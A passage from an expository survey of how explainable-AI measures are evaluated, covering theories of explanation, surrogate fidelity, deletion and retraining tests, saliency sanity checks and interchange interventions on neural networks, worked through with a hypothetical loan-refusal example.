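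This standard counts aspects and details, so a leaflet on income, debt, payment history and the approval threshold is rated more similar to Ben's refusal than a leaflet on income alone. Carnap's similarity was instead what Mattioli describes as a principled resemblance, which allows the new concept to differ a good deal from the old if that makes it more useful.

The step from concepts to explanations also needs more argument. According to the survey, explication and explainable information "share a common ground", since both make something clearer. But the bank could define "refusal" as exactly as it liked without explaining why it refused Ben. And because the meaning of fruitfulness varies with the theory, two measures that both cover fruitfulness may have nothing in common.

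### Which measures go where

The 2021 survey has a table with eight rows. Sapienza and colleagues expanded the survey in 2022 as *Metrics, Explainability and the European AI Act Proposal*. Sovrano and Vitali's paper on the Degree of Explainability, the measure based on basic questions, has a table with eleven rows. These include all eight rows from the 2021 survey, so one table can show both. S, E and F stand for similarity, exactness and fruitfulness.

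| Measures | Kind of explanans | Closest theory | Criteria | In the 2021 table? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, completeness | Rules | Causal realism | S, F | Yes |
| Fidelity, unambiguity, interpretability, interactivity | Rules | Causal realism | S, E, F | Yes |
| Monotonicity, non-sensitivity, effective complexity | Feature attribution | Causal realism | E, F (in 2021: S, F) | Yes |
| Performance difference, number of rules, number of features, stability | Rules | Causal realism | E, F | No |
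| System Causability Scale | Any | Causal realism, cognitive science, naturalism | E, F | Yes |
| Satisfaction, trust, mental models, curiosity, performance | Any | Cognitive science, naturalism | E, F | Yes |
| Usability (effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction) | Any | Cognitive science, naturalism | E, F | No |
| Proximity, sparsity, adequacy (coverage) | Examples | Constructive empiricism | E | Yes |
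| Non-representativeness, diversity | Examples | Constructive empiricism | S, F | Yes |
| Relevance mass accuracy, relevance rank accuracy | Heatmap | Constructive empiricism | S, E | No |
| Degree of Explainability | Text | Ordinary language philosophy | S, E, F | Yes |

Sovrano and Vitali conclude that most measures fit causal realism or cognitive science, and seven of the eleven rows come under at least one of the two. Causal realism has five rows, while cognitive science and constructive empiricism have three each. But one of the cognitive science rows, usability, covers seven papers. Counted by papers, cognitive science has nine, causal realism five and constructive empiricism three.

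Scientific realism (listed here as naturalism) and cognitive science always appear in the same rows, so neither has a measure of its own. The measures in those rows, and only those, need participants. If people do better on a quiz after reading an explanans, they may have repaired a mental model or made their beliefs more coherent, and the two can't be told apart from the quiz score. The five theories therefore sort the measures into only four groups, one of which overlaps with causal realism.

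The only measure classified under ordinary language philosophy is Sovrano and Vitali's own. They say that practically no other work in XAI explicitly mentions a theory from that tradition, but they also argue that Achinstein's theory is already implicit in the field because so many researchers describe their methods as answering questions. By that reasoning, some measures in other rows, such as those concerned with answering contrastive why-questions, could also have gone under ordinary language philosophy.

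### How far the assignments can be trusted

Researchers who propose a measure seldom name a theory of explanation, so anyone classifying the measures has to infer it. The survey calls its classification qualitative and gives no procedure for making the inference. The later table changes the heading from "supporting theory" to the more cautious "closest supporting theory". Assigning the criteria is also a matter of judgement. For monotonicity, non-sensitivity and effective complexity, the entry changed from similarity and fruitfulness to exactness and fruitfulness, although the source for the measures stayed the same.

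In the tables, the kind of explanans predicts the theory almost perfectly. Every row for rules is under causal realism, every row for examples is under constructive empiricism, and every row for measures that work on anything is under cognitive science and naturalism. This is partly reasonable, since a counterfactual example does answer a contrastive question. But the tables may mostly classify explanantia, which other surveys already do, and the theories may add little.

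Some placements support this suspicion. The number of rules in a rule list measures brevity, and counting rules does not depend on a view of causes. A heatmap is a feature attribution for an image, yet the tables put measures for attributions under causal realism and measures for heatmaps under constructive empiricism. The heatmap measures score how much of the colour falls on regions already known to be relevant, which does not clearly involve a contrast.

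Fidelity is also a doubtful case. For a rule list, it usually means how often the rules give the same output as the model. The income rule has perfect fidelity in this sense, yet it omits two of the three inputs that produce the score, so this measure can't test whether a rule describes the causes. Mattioli argues more generally that a surrogate resembles the original model in what it does, and that reproducing a model's inputs and outputs doesn't reveal its causal structure.

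The classification lists the System Causability Scale, a questionnaire, under three theories. This could be correct, since several theories might imply that a good explanation should score well on it. But then the measure doesn't presuppose any one of them, and a researcher can't tell from the label which theory a good score would support.

The sample is also small and selective. The eight 2021 rows come from seven papers and the eleven later rows from sixteen, compared with the 362 publications in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues. Sovrano and colleagues chose not to focus on measures that apply only to attributions computed after the fact, because they wanted methods that might also work for other kinds of explanation. The tables still include one row for attributions, but they omit the deletion test and its many variants. These would probably belong under causal realism, since the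 evaluator changes an input and observes the effect. The share of causal measures in the tables is therefore weak evidence about the field.

Other authors would have started from a different list of theories. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022) sets out the main modern accounts but leaves out Achinstein, van Fraassen and cognitive science. It includes Salmon's statistical-relevance account, in which facts explain an event by changing its probability, and Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, in which one pattern of argument explains a whole class of phenomena. Unificationism would suit measures of rule lists. The income rule covers eight applicants with one pattern, which Kitcher's account treats as a virtue even if the rule doesn't identify causes.

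Researchers also disagree about whether philosophers' theories of explanation apply to AI at all. Mattioli describes a proposal by Erasmus and colleagues to apply four accounts of scientific explanation, including Hempel's, to neural networks. Andrés Páez considers this untenable and wants to start from what helps people understand. Mattioli warns that anyone who applies the accounts directly may inherit the problems philosophers found in them, as with the loan letter that passed Hempel's test.

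None of this refutes the idea behind the classification. *How can we trust opaque systems?* holds that different types of explanation may be best for different goals, and a bank that wants to find a fault in its formula needs a different explanation from the one Ben needs. It is worth asking what a good score would be evidence of, even when a table gives a bad answer. But answering that requires examining what each measure does, since its name and the kind of explanans it applies to are poor guides.

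### Whether an explanation has to be true

Unlike Zhou and colleagues, Sovrano and colleagues leave soundness out of their classification. They regard truth as a complement to explainability rather than part of it, and they note that Carnap's criteria don't mention it. They also argue that science contains high-quality explanations that are wrong, and that highly correct information can explain very poorly. Newton's account of the tides might be a good explanation that is wrong, since his theory of gravity is not strictly true. The printout of a billion weights is correct but explains very poorly.

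Sovrano and Vitali say that the Degree of Explainability assumes the information is correct, and that researchers should always use it together with measures of correctness. The dispute is therefore partly over what the word "explainability" should cover.

Some philosophers think understanding can involve some falsehood. Catherine Elgin, in Mattioli's summary, argues that understanding comes in degrees and that idealisations can contribute to it even though they aren't entirely true. Jonathan Kvanvig takes a middle position, in which a person who understands a subject may be wrong about peripheral matters but not about central ones. The income rule could count as a useful idealisation, because Ben can learn from it what he lacks even though the bank doesn't calculate that way.

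The letter contains a more harmful kind of falsehood. Because of it, Ben could spend a year repairing his payment history, apply again, and find that his score is still 0.4. Kvanvig's distinction doesn't obviously excuse this falsehood, because a reason that Ben acts on is hardly peripheral to him.

Hempel took the opposite view from the survey, requiring both the explanans and the explanandum to be true. He called something that met every condition except truth a merely potential explanation. Others relaxed the truth requirement without abandoning it. Ernest Nagel, for instance, asked for reasonable evidence in favour of the explanans and no compelling reason to think it false.

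According to *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), causal theorists also share the assumption that radically false statements can't be part of an explanation. If they are right, a measure that presupposes causal realism has to test whether an explanation is true. This is awkward for the survey, which assigns more rows to causal realism than to any other theory.

In 2021 Sovrano and colleagues excluded truth, which they called soundness, but several measures in the tables test for it. Fidelity checks whether a surrogate's outputs match the model's. Non-sensitivity checks whether the features with zero attribution are the ones that don't affect the model's output. Sovrano and colleagues listed both under similarity, meaning resemblance to the explanandum, so their classification still includes truth in part.

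Most XAI researchers treat fidelity as central, and they have a reason to. Physicists can safely use Newton's theory, though it is false, because experiments have shown where it goes wrong, but Ben can't run experiments on the bank's formula and sees only the letter. On the survey's reading of Carnap, a clear, detailed and relevant letter with false reasons could outscore a vague but true one on both similarity and exactness. Mattioli accepts that understanding may not require strict truth, but concludes that explanations of AI systems should still rest on verifiable evidence. For the bank, that means checking the letter against the formula before scoring how well it explains.

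## Causal measures of input features and surrogates

Before the bank can check the letter against the formula, it has to decide what counts as a match. Wesley Salmon held that explaining an event means describing the causes that produced it. On this view, an explanation of Ben's refusal must name the inputs that moved his score and leave out those that didn't. A measure must then compare the inputs the explanation names with those that actually move the model's output.

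This kind of measure suits models unusually well because they can be rerun with an input removed, unlike a patient's illness, which nobody can rerun without the smoking. The bank can rerun Anna's application without her income in a fraction of a second. Rerunning the application shows that her income affects her score, but not how. Salmon wanted an explanation to give the whole chain from cause to effect, so measures that use only a model's inputs and outputs test only part of what causal realism requires.

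### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

Sovrano and colleagues class the fidelity of rule lists as a causal measure, although it involves no intervention. A researcher runs the surrogate and the model on the same inputs and computes

fidelity = (number of inputs on which they agree) / (number of inputs tested)

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes a surrogate's fidelity as its accuracy measured against the black box's output instead of the true answer, so a good surrogate also copies the black box's mistakes.

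The income rule has a fidelity of 1, since it matches all 8 of the bank's possible decisions. It omits debt and payment history, which is harmless if the explanandum is the decision but not if it is the score, because those two causes move the score by 0.3. A researcher could detect the omission by comparing scores instead of decisions. The best guess from income alone is 0.725 for applicants with a stable income and 0.325 for the rest, and these guesses account for only about 70% of the variance in the eight scores.

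The result also depends on which inputs the researcher tests. If 95 of every 100 applicants have a stable income, the useless rule "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 0.95.

A surrogate can match every past decision and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose every past applicant with a stable income also had a payroll account, and nobody else did. The rule "approve applicants with a payroll account" would match every past decision, although the formula has no such input. To show that the rule is wrong, someone would have to submit a made-up application with a payroll account and no stable income.

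Researchers often score a surrogate for a single input by R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, found a case where this score was misleading. They trained a decision tree to tell apart the twelve copyists of a medieval Bible by features of the handwriting and page layout. The tree's rules were readable, so they could check LIME's explanation of its answer for one page. With the original features, LIME ranked the features that the tree used at the top and correctly showed which of them counted for and against the tree's answer. Its R² was 0.13. After they overwrote three randomly chosen features with an absurd value, LIME confused some of the evidence for and against the answer, but its R² rose to 0.39. This example of one page and one tree shows that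 a better fit can go with a worse explanation, but not how often this happens.

### Scoring a set of rules

A rule list can also agree with the model and still be hard to use, for example because two rules give conflicting answers. Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, build surrogates from rules on two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as patients over 50, and inner rules give the model's label within that group. They turn three properties into counts:

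| Property | What they count | The income rule, written as two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Cases that a rule covers but that the model labels differently, summed over the rules | 0 |
| Unambiguity | Cases that satisfy two rules at once, summed over all pairs of rules; cases that satisfy at least one rule | 0 overlaps; 8 of 8 covered |
| Interpretability | Rules; conditions in the longest rule; conditions in total; outer groups; features that occur on both levels | 2 rules with 1 condition each |

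Their algorithm searches for the rule set with the best weighted sum of five of these counts, within limits on the others. Adding debt or payment history to the income rule would only worsen this sum, since there is no disagreement left for the extra conditions to remove.

They also want people to be able to explore the model. A loan officer curious about debt could make it the outer condition and would find the same income rule under "low debt" and "high debt". This would correctly show that debt never changes a decision.

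Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on records of about 33,000 people that a neural network had classified as depressed or healthy. With ten conditions per rule on average, their rules matched the network's classifications in about 85% of cases, while the rival methods needed at least twenty conditions to do as well. In a study with 33 participants, people who saw these rules answered 94.5% of questions correctly, compared with 89.2% and 83.7% for two rival kinds of rules, and they answered faster. But the sample question is about what follows from the rules on the screen, so a participant could answer it correctly and still be wrong about the network wherever its classifications differ from the rules.

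*How do I fool you?* (2019), a paper on misleading explanations of black boxes, uses the same counts. They suit that purpose because none of them tests whether the rules mention the inputs the model uses, so the payroll rule would score as well as the income rule on all of them.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test replaces observation with intervention. The usual version comes from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, though *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) credits Samek and colleagues with a similar measure from 2016. The steps are:

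1. Run the model on the original input and record its output.
2. Remove the features with the highest attributions and run the model again.
3. Continue down the ranking until no features remain.
4. Plot the output against the fraction of features removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area is good because the output should fall quickly if the top-ranked features caused it. For Anna, "removing" a feature means setting it to 0. Removing her features in the order I, D, H takes her score from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.4 and then 0.1. Joining the four points with straight lines gives an area of (0.8/2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1/2)/3, or 0.417.

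| Order of removal | Anna's score after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Area |
|---|---|---|
| I, D, H | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.417 |
| D, I, H | 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.550 |
| D, H, I | 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.583 |

The test correctly gives a better score to the order that puts income first. But it uses only the ranking, so attributions of 0.4, 0.15 and 0.15 score the same as attributions of 100, 2 and 1.

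The insertion test instead starts from an input with every feature removed and restores features from the top of the ranking, so a large area under the score curve indicates a good ranking. Restoring Anna's features in the order I, D, H gives scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, for an area of 0.583. Low debt adds 0.3 and a clean history adds nothing. When the features were removed in that same order, removing low debt had no effect and removing the clean history lowered the score by 0.3. Which of the two features accounts for the 0.3 therefore depends on the test.

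RISE is also the name of an explanation method, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It covers a photograph with thousands of random masks, records the network's confidence each time, and gives a high attribution to pixels that were visible when confidence was high. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, RISE had the best deletion area for one widely used network, at 0.108 against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. It also had the best insertion area, at 0.727 against 0.694 and 0.677. These leads are real but modest, and Freiesleben and König criticize this pattern, in which a method has a natural advantage because the test masks pixels just as the method does.

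According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion also favours heatmaps that sharply mark a few important regions, while insertion favours spread-out ones, because these also restore secondary information early on. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one. That is a good reason to trust the beginning of a deletion curve, but not the end, where the photograph is entirely black.

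### Importance as lost certainty

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez begin from a more exact claim about what an attribution should mean. They hold that a feature matters to the extent that the prediction would be imprecise if we didn't know the feature's value. To compute this, they keep the other features fixed, draw new values for feature i, and average the resulting error:

eᵢ = average of ℓ(y*, f(x* with feature i redrawn))

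Here x* is the input, y* is the model's output for it, and ℓ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference. They derive three measures from this. The right-hand column applies them to Anna's attribution, assuming squared error and redrawn values that are equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Measure | Definition | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the values eᵢ | 1 |
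| Non-sensitivity | Number of features that have either a zero attribution or a zero eᵢ, but not both | 2 |
| Effective complexity | Smallest number of top-ranked features that keeps the average error below a chosen tolerance when the rest are redrawn | 2, for a tolerance of 0.01 |

Redrawing Anna's income gives an average error of 0.08. Redrawing only her debt or only her payment history gives 0, because the other feature keeps the model's output the same. Her attribution ranks income first and the other two equal, so it is perfectly monotonic. But it gives debt and payment history 0.15 each although their eᵢ is zero, so both count as mistakes under non-sensitivity. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez take a zero eᵢ to mean that the model doesn't depend on the feature. That is false here, because debt would matter for an applicant with a flawed payment history.

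Effective complexity handles Anna's debt and history better. With only income fixed, redrawing the other two together gives an average error of 0.0225, which exceeds the tolerance. Fixing one of them as well brings the error to zero. The measure therefore captures the joint effect of debt and history, but the result depends on the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.03, fixing income alone would be enough.

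Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested the measures on a mathematical function of six variables, two of which have no effect on its output. They compared random attributions with three methods based on the gradient, which is how steeply the output changes as each input changes. One of these methods, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

| Method | Monotonicity (high is good) | Non-sensitivity (low is good) | Effective complexity |
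|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.99 | 0 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0 | 4 |
| Random | 0.12 | 2 | 6 |

Integrated gradients are judged less faithful in this case because they rank one variable too low. That judgment holds only if attributions are meant to measure lost certainty. Integrated gradients divide the difference between the output and its value at a baseline among the input variables, so the low score may accurately measure that variable's share of the difference.

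For a network classifying a short news item by topic, integrated gradients scored poorly on monotonicity (0.20) but had the lowest effective complexity, at 6 words compared with 13 and 17 for the other two methods. The researchers then kept each method's top words and replaced the rest at random. The network kept its answer 75% to 77% of the time with all three methods. Integrated gradients had therefore found a small group of words that was nearly sufficient for the network's answer, even though it ranked the individual words poorly.

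### Redundant features and unnatural inputs

Because Anna's low debt and clean history can stand in for each other, a researcher who deletes one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters. That conclusion does not follow from Salmon's theory, since both features are part of how the formula reached 0.8. Deleting features in groups reveals the dependence, but the number of groups grows quickly, from eight subsets for three features to more than a billion for thirty.

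A second difficulty is that removal may produce an input unlike anything the model has seen, such as a photograph with a blacked-out patch. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that this can add misleading evidence. For example, a classifier may report a balloon when it sees an oval region on a blank canvas. For this reason, they start the insertion test from a blurred photograph. They don't use blur for deletion, because a good classifier fills in small blurred patches from the surroundings and its score barely falls.

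*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how much unfamiliar images can reduce a network's accuracy. A standard network classified 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with an average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had therefore survived, but the original network couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on such images. A steep deletion curve may therefore mainly reflect how much the altered images differ from the training images.

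The definition of eᵢ involves the same choice in another form. Redrawing a feature without regard to the others may create impossible combinations. Drawing only values that fit the others avoids this, but the result then depends partly on how the features are related in the data. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez leave the choice open, saying it depends on whether one wants to be true to the model or true to the data.

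### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues address this problem by retraining the network after every removal, a procedure they call ROAR (remove and retrain). An attribution method first ranks the pixels of every training and test photograph. The researchers then replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, train new networks from scratch on the altered photographs, and measure their accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the method. For comparison, they remove random pixels and pixels that a simple edge detector selects without using any network.

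They applied this to 18 attribution methods and three collections of photographs, training five networks for each condition. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) did no better than random removal, and generally worse. Without retraining, all three had appeared to work. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions for several noisy copies of a photograph, didn't help either. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages the squared attributions and one that takes their variance, clearly beat random removal in all three collections.

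Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that ROAR doesn't measure fidelity, which would make these results less alarming. The retrained network is a different model, and it may use features that the original ignored. For example, if a bank's formula used only debt, and every applicant with low debt also had a clean payment history, a model retrained without debt would use payment history and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then rate debt as unimportant, although it was the only feature the original formula used. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez say that ROAR measures the interpretability of the data rather than of the model.

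Hooker and colleagues anticipated part of this, replying that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. They add that testing several levels of removal should reveal redundancy, because accuracy should drop suddenly once the last copy is removed. This works if the ranking puts the copies close together. In the example, a correct attribution ranks debt first and the unused payment history last, so accuracy would drop late and the attribution would look poor.

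Their own demonstration on artificial data is open to a similar doubt. They generated 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and ranked them in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it stayed flat until the 12 uninformative features had been removed, which seems right. But all 16 features share a common source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 to cancel some of the noise in the other 4. If the trained model did this, it really used those 12 features, and the fall in accuracy without retraining was partly correct.

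Retraining also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three repetitions, which required 120 training runs. This was too many for ImageNet, so the paper reports results only for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images.

Another objection to ROAR is that it appears to favour blurry heatmaps. When *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, its method scored slightly below two others that produce smoother heatmaps. Smoothing the finished heatmaps removed the gap. Blurring a heatmap can't add information about the network, so an improvement from blurring alone suggests a fault in the measure. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind in both ROAR and the related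 procedure ROAD. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are nearly duplicates, so a network can recover from scattered gaps more easily than from one large gap.

This may explain part of the success of the two winning methods, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that they tend to remove whole objects. It can't fully explain the rankings, because random removal is as scattered as possible and still lowered accuracy more than plain gradients did.

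### Randomising the model

Another solution is to alter the network and leave the photographs intact. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reason that if a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. They replace the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compare the heatmap at each stage with the original. In a separate test, they train a network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compare its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

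Gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. In the weight test, the heatmaps from the two failing methods hardly changed, however much of the network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using any network. Someone using such heatmaps to debug a network could see much the same reassuring picture whether the network worked or had learned nothing.

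For integrated gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps. The outline of a bird stayed visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation with the original heatmap stayed high when they ignored the signs of the attributions. When they included the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. A developer would therefore say the method fails if they look only at which pixels matter, but passes if they distinguish evidence for and against.

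Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise the main objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct heatmap for a trained network highlights the digit, and a heatmap for a random network may well highlight it too. The two can look alike even when the method works correctly. ImageNet photographs, which tend to have one object in the centre, may have the same problem. In causal terms, the task confounds the comparison because it influences both what the network learns and which pictures the researcher tests.

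Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the trained and random networks should attend to different things. In one, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one. The method did as well as the plain gradient, which Adebayo and colleagues had ranked far above it.

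This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but it doesn't make the method safe for ordinary photographs. The original finding still holds for those, and they are what most users have. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence also consists largely of example heatmaps that readers must judge by eye. Their more lasting point is that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, because both methods pass once the task is suitable.

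Researchers still use the test and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the layers of a new image classifier, finds little similarity between the heatmaps before and after, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass the test.

### Controls and evaluation cards

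Some recent repairs keep the deletion test, which takes little compute, and add safeguards. For example, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) accepts a heatmap only if deleting its region changes the detector's output more than the best trivial control does. If any hole in a picture changes the output, the control will change it too, so the heatmap gets no credit for that effect. The safeguard is incomplete because a method could still pick regions whose removal looks especially odd.

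Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, list this as a way of gaming the deletion test. They propose that anyone who introduces a measure should fill in a standard card listing the measure's assumptions, supporting evidence, ways to game it and failure cases. In their sample card, for the area under the deletion curve, they list correlated features as a known failure case, warn that the result is highly sensitive to what replaces the deleted features, and advise against using the measure without an insertion test or a correction for unnatural inputs. If deletion and insertion conflict, they give priority to deletion when the purpose is to find features the model can't do without, as in a safety audit.

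A card doesn't fix the measure, but it would let readers see which problems a study had dealt with. On the sample card, a high deletion score is good, whereas for Petsiuk and colleagues a small area under the deletion curve is good. Anyone who read their figures by the card's convention would rank the methods backwards.

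## Causal measures of network internals and of language models' stated reasons

Two models can respond identically to every deletion of an input and still compute their answers differently. A researcher has to intervene inside the models to tell them apart. The philosophers James Woodward and Carl Craver, who refined the causal view after Salmon, give different accounts of what such an intervention should establish.

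For Woodward, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, provided the change does not affect the second by any other route. This solves the flagpole problem. A taller pole casts a longer shadow, but moving the light to lengthen the shadow does not change the pole's height. The definition also works for Anna's debt and payment history, because Woodward lets the experimenter hold the other factors at any values. Low debt raises the score of someone with a flawed history.

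Craver, who writes mainly about neuroscience, wants an explanation to show the parts of a mechanism, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. By his test, interfering with a working part should change what the whole does, and activating the whole should change the part.

Neuroscientists can rarely run such tests cleanly, but anyone with a neural network's weights can read and overwrite every number in it. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks, relies on this access.

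### Swapping one internal state

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a small network that gives every applicant the same score as before. Unit A is 1 only for applicants with low debt, and unit B is 1 only for applicants with a clean history but not low debt. The network adds 0.3 for each unit that is on. No applicant turns on both, so the scores match the formula's. A researcher wrongly proposes that A represents "careful with credit", meaning that it is 1 for anyone with low debt or a clean history.

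An *interchange intervention* tests the proposal by copying an internal state from one run of the network into another:

1. Run the network on Anna, the base input. A is 1, B is 0, and her score is 0.8.
2. Run it on Carla, the source input, who has a clean history and nothing else. A is 0 and B is 1.
3. Work out what the proposed explanation predicts. Carla is careful with credit too, so copying A from her run into Anna's should change nothing, and Anna should stay at 0.8.
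4. Copy A's value from Carla's run into Anna's and let the network finish. Both units are now off and the score is 0.5, so the prediction was wrong.

The researcher repeats this for many pairs and computes

interchange intervention accuracy = (swaps where the output matches the prediction) / (swaps tested)

The eight possible applicants make 64 ordered pairs, counting each applicant paired with themselves. The explanation predicts the score correctly for 40 of these pairs, an accuracy of 0.625. No test of inputs and outputs alone could have found the error, because the network and the formula give the same score for every applicant.

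The accuracy depends on what counts as a match, which *PLOT* (2026) leaves to the task. If the researcher compares only approvals and refusals, the same wrong explanation scores 60 out of 64. The accuracy also depends on the choice of pairs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory behind the score, set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), does not specify which interventions to evaluate. If the bank's files contained nobody with a clean history and high debt, the explanation would score 36 out of 36.

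*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are true. It is right for all four possible inputs. The proposed explanation is that its first internal unit represents the first input and its second unit represents the second. This explanation predicts the wrong answer for 6 of 32 swaps, so its accuracy is 81.25%. In one of these swaps, the first unit has the value 0.45, copied from a run where the first input was true, and the second has 0.5, from a run where the second input was true. The explanation therefore predicts "true", but the network answers "false" because it answers "true" only when the two values total more than 1.

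No input to this network produces 0.45 and 0.5 together. Researchers often prefer swaps to deletion because a swap gives each part a value it would take for some real input, but the combination of values can still be unnatural. In the loan network, 8 of the 24 failed swaps turn on both units at once. Someone explaining only how the network treats real applicants could fairly discount those 8, but the other 16 would still count against the explanation.

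### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers used to choose their own tasks and measures to test each new method for finding parts of a network. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), offers a common test. It uses four small language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and tasks such as two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, and completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

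One half of the benchmark scores methods for finding a *circuit*, the subset of components and connections that performs a task. The evaluator gives everything outside the circuit the values from a different input, chosen to push the model toward a different answer. If the circuit contains what matters, the model should keep its original answer. The score for one circuit is

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

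where m is how strongly the model favours the original answer over the other one, and "nothing" means that every component has been replaced. An f of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the whole model does.

A method could get a high f by including most of the network, so the evaluator computes f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. Mueller and colleagues summarise the curve in two ways, because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different aims. The area under the curve is higher for circuits that do the task well, including those that do it better than the whole model. The area between the curve and 1 is closer to a measure of fidelity. It grows with any departure from the model, and a larger area is a worse score, so a circuit does worse if it leaves out the parts that make the model less certain of its answer.

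Random circuits scored about 0.7 on this second measure, where 0 is best. The best method overall, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, scored 0.03 for GPT-2 and 0.02 for Qwen-2.5 on the Mary and John task. Measuring each connection's effect exactly, by replacing it and running the model again, scored 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run this slow method on too few examples, and that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict what happens when many are replaced together. Anna's debt and payment history are a small example of the second problem.

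The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular variable inside the model. If a model adds numbers the way children learn to, something in it should represent the carried 1. The evaluator runs the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and on 30 + 47, which doesn't. Copying the supposed carry from the second run into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

The table gives interchange intervention accuracies, in percent, for Llama-3.1, averaged over the model's layers, with the best layer in brackets.

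| Where the method looks for the variable | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Continent of a city | The carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to maximise the score (distributed alignment search) | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected features from a sparse autoencoder | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| The whole internal state at one place | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

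A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal state as many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that people can interpret each one. On this benchmark, its features were generally no better than plain neurons. This result is disappointing for a popular method, but it covers only variables that the researchers had named in advance, and people also use autoencoders to discover variables they hadn't thought of.

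The carry results are poor for every method, and for another model, Gemma-2, they are no better than chance. The benchmark can't show whether these models add without carrying or represent the carry in a form that the methods can't detect.

High scores are ambiguous too, especially for trained methods. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which is limited to rotations of the internal state. In a contest based on the benchmark, one team added non-linear steps and raised the average accuracy for a city's country from 58% to 70%. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, warn that a flexible enough search can find variables that the model doesn't contain, because the search learns to compute them. They ask for more controls. One possible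 control, borrowed from the tests with random weights, would be to run the same search on an untrained network, where a high score would come from the search.

A variable that passes is still only part of what Craver requires. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues propose that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. This is a small mechanism, because it describes two parts and their order. The accuracies, measured separately for each variable, give good support for both, but they don't show how the model works out the position. The proposed explanation treats that step as a lookup table.

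### Why a fluent reason may not be the real one

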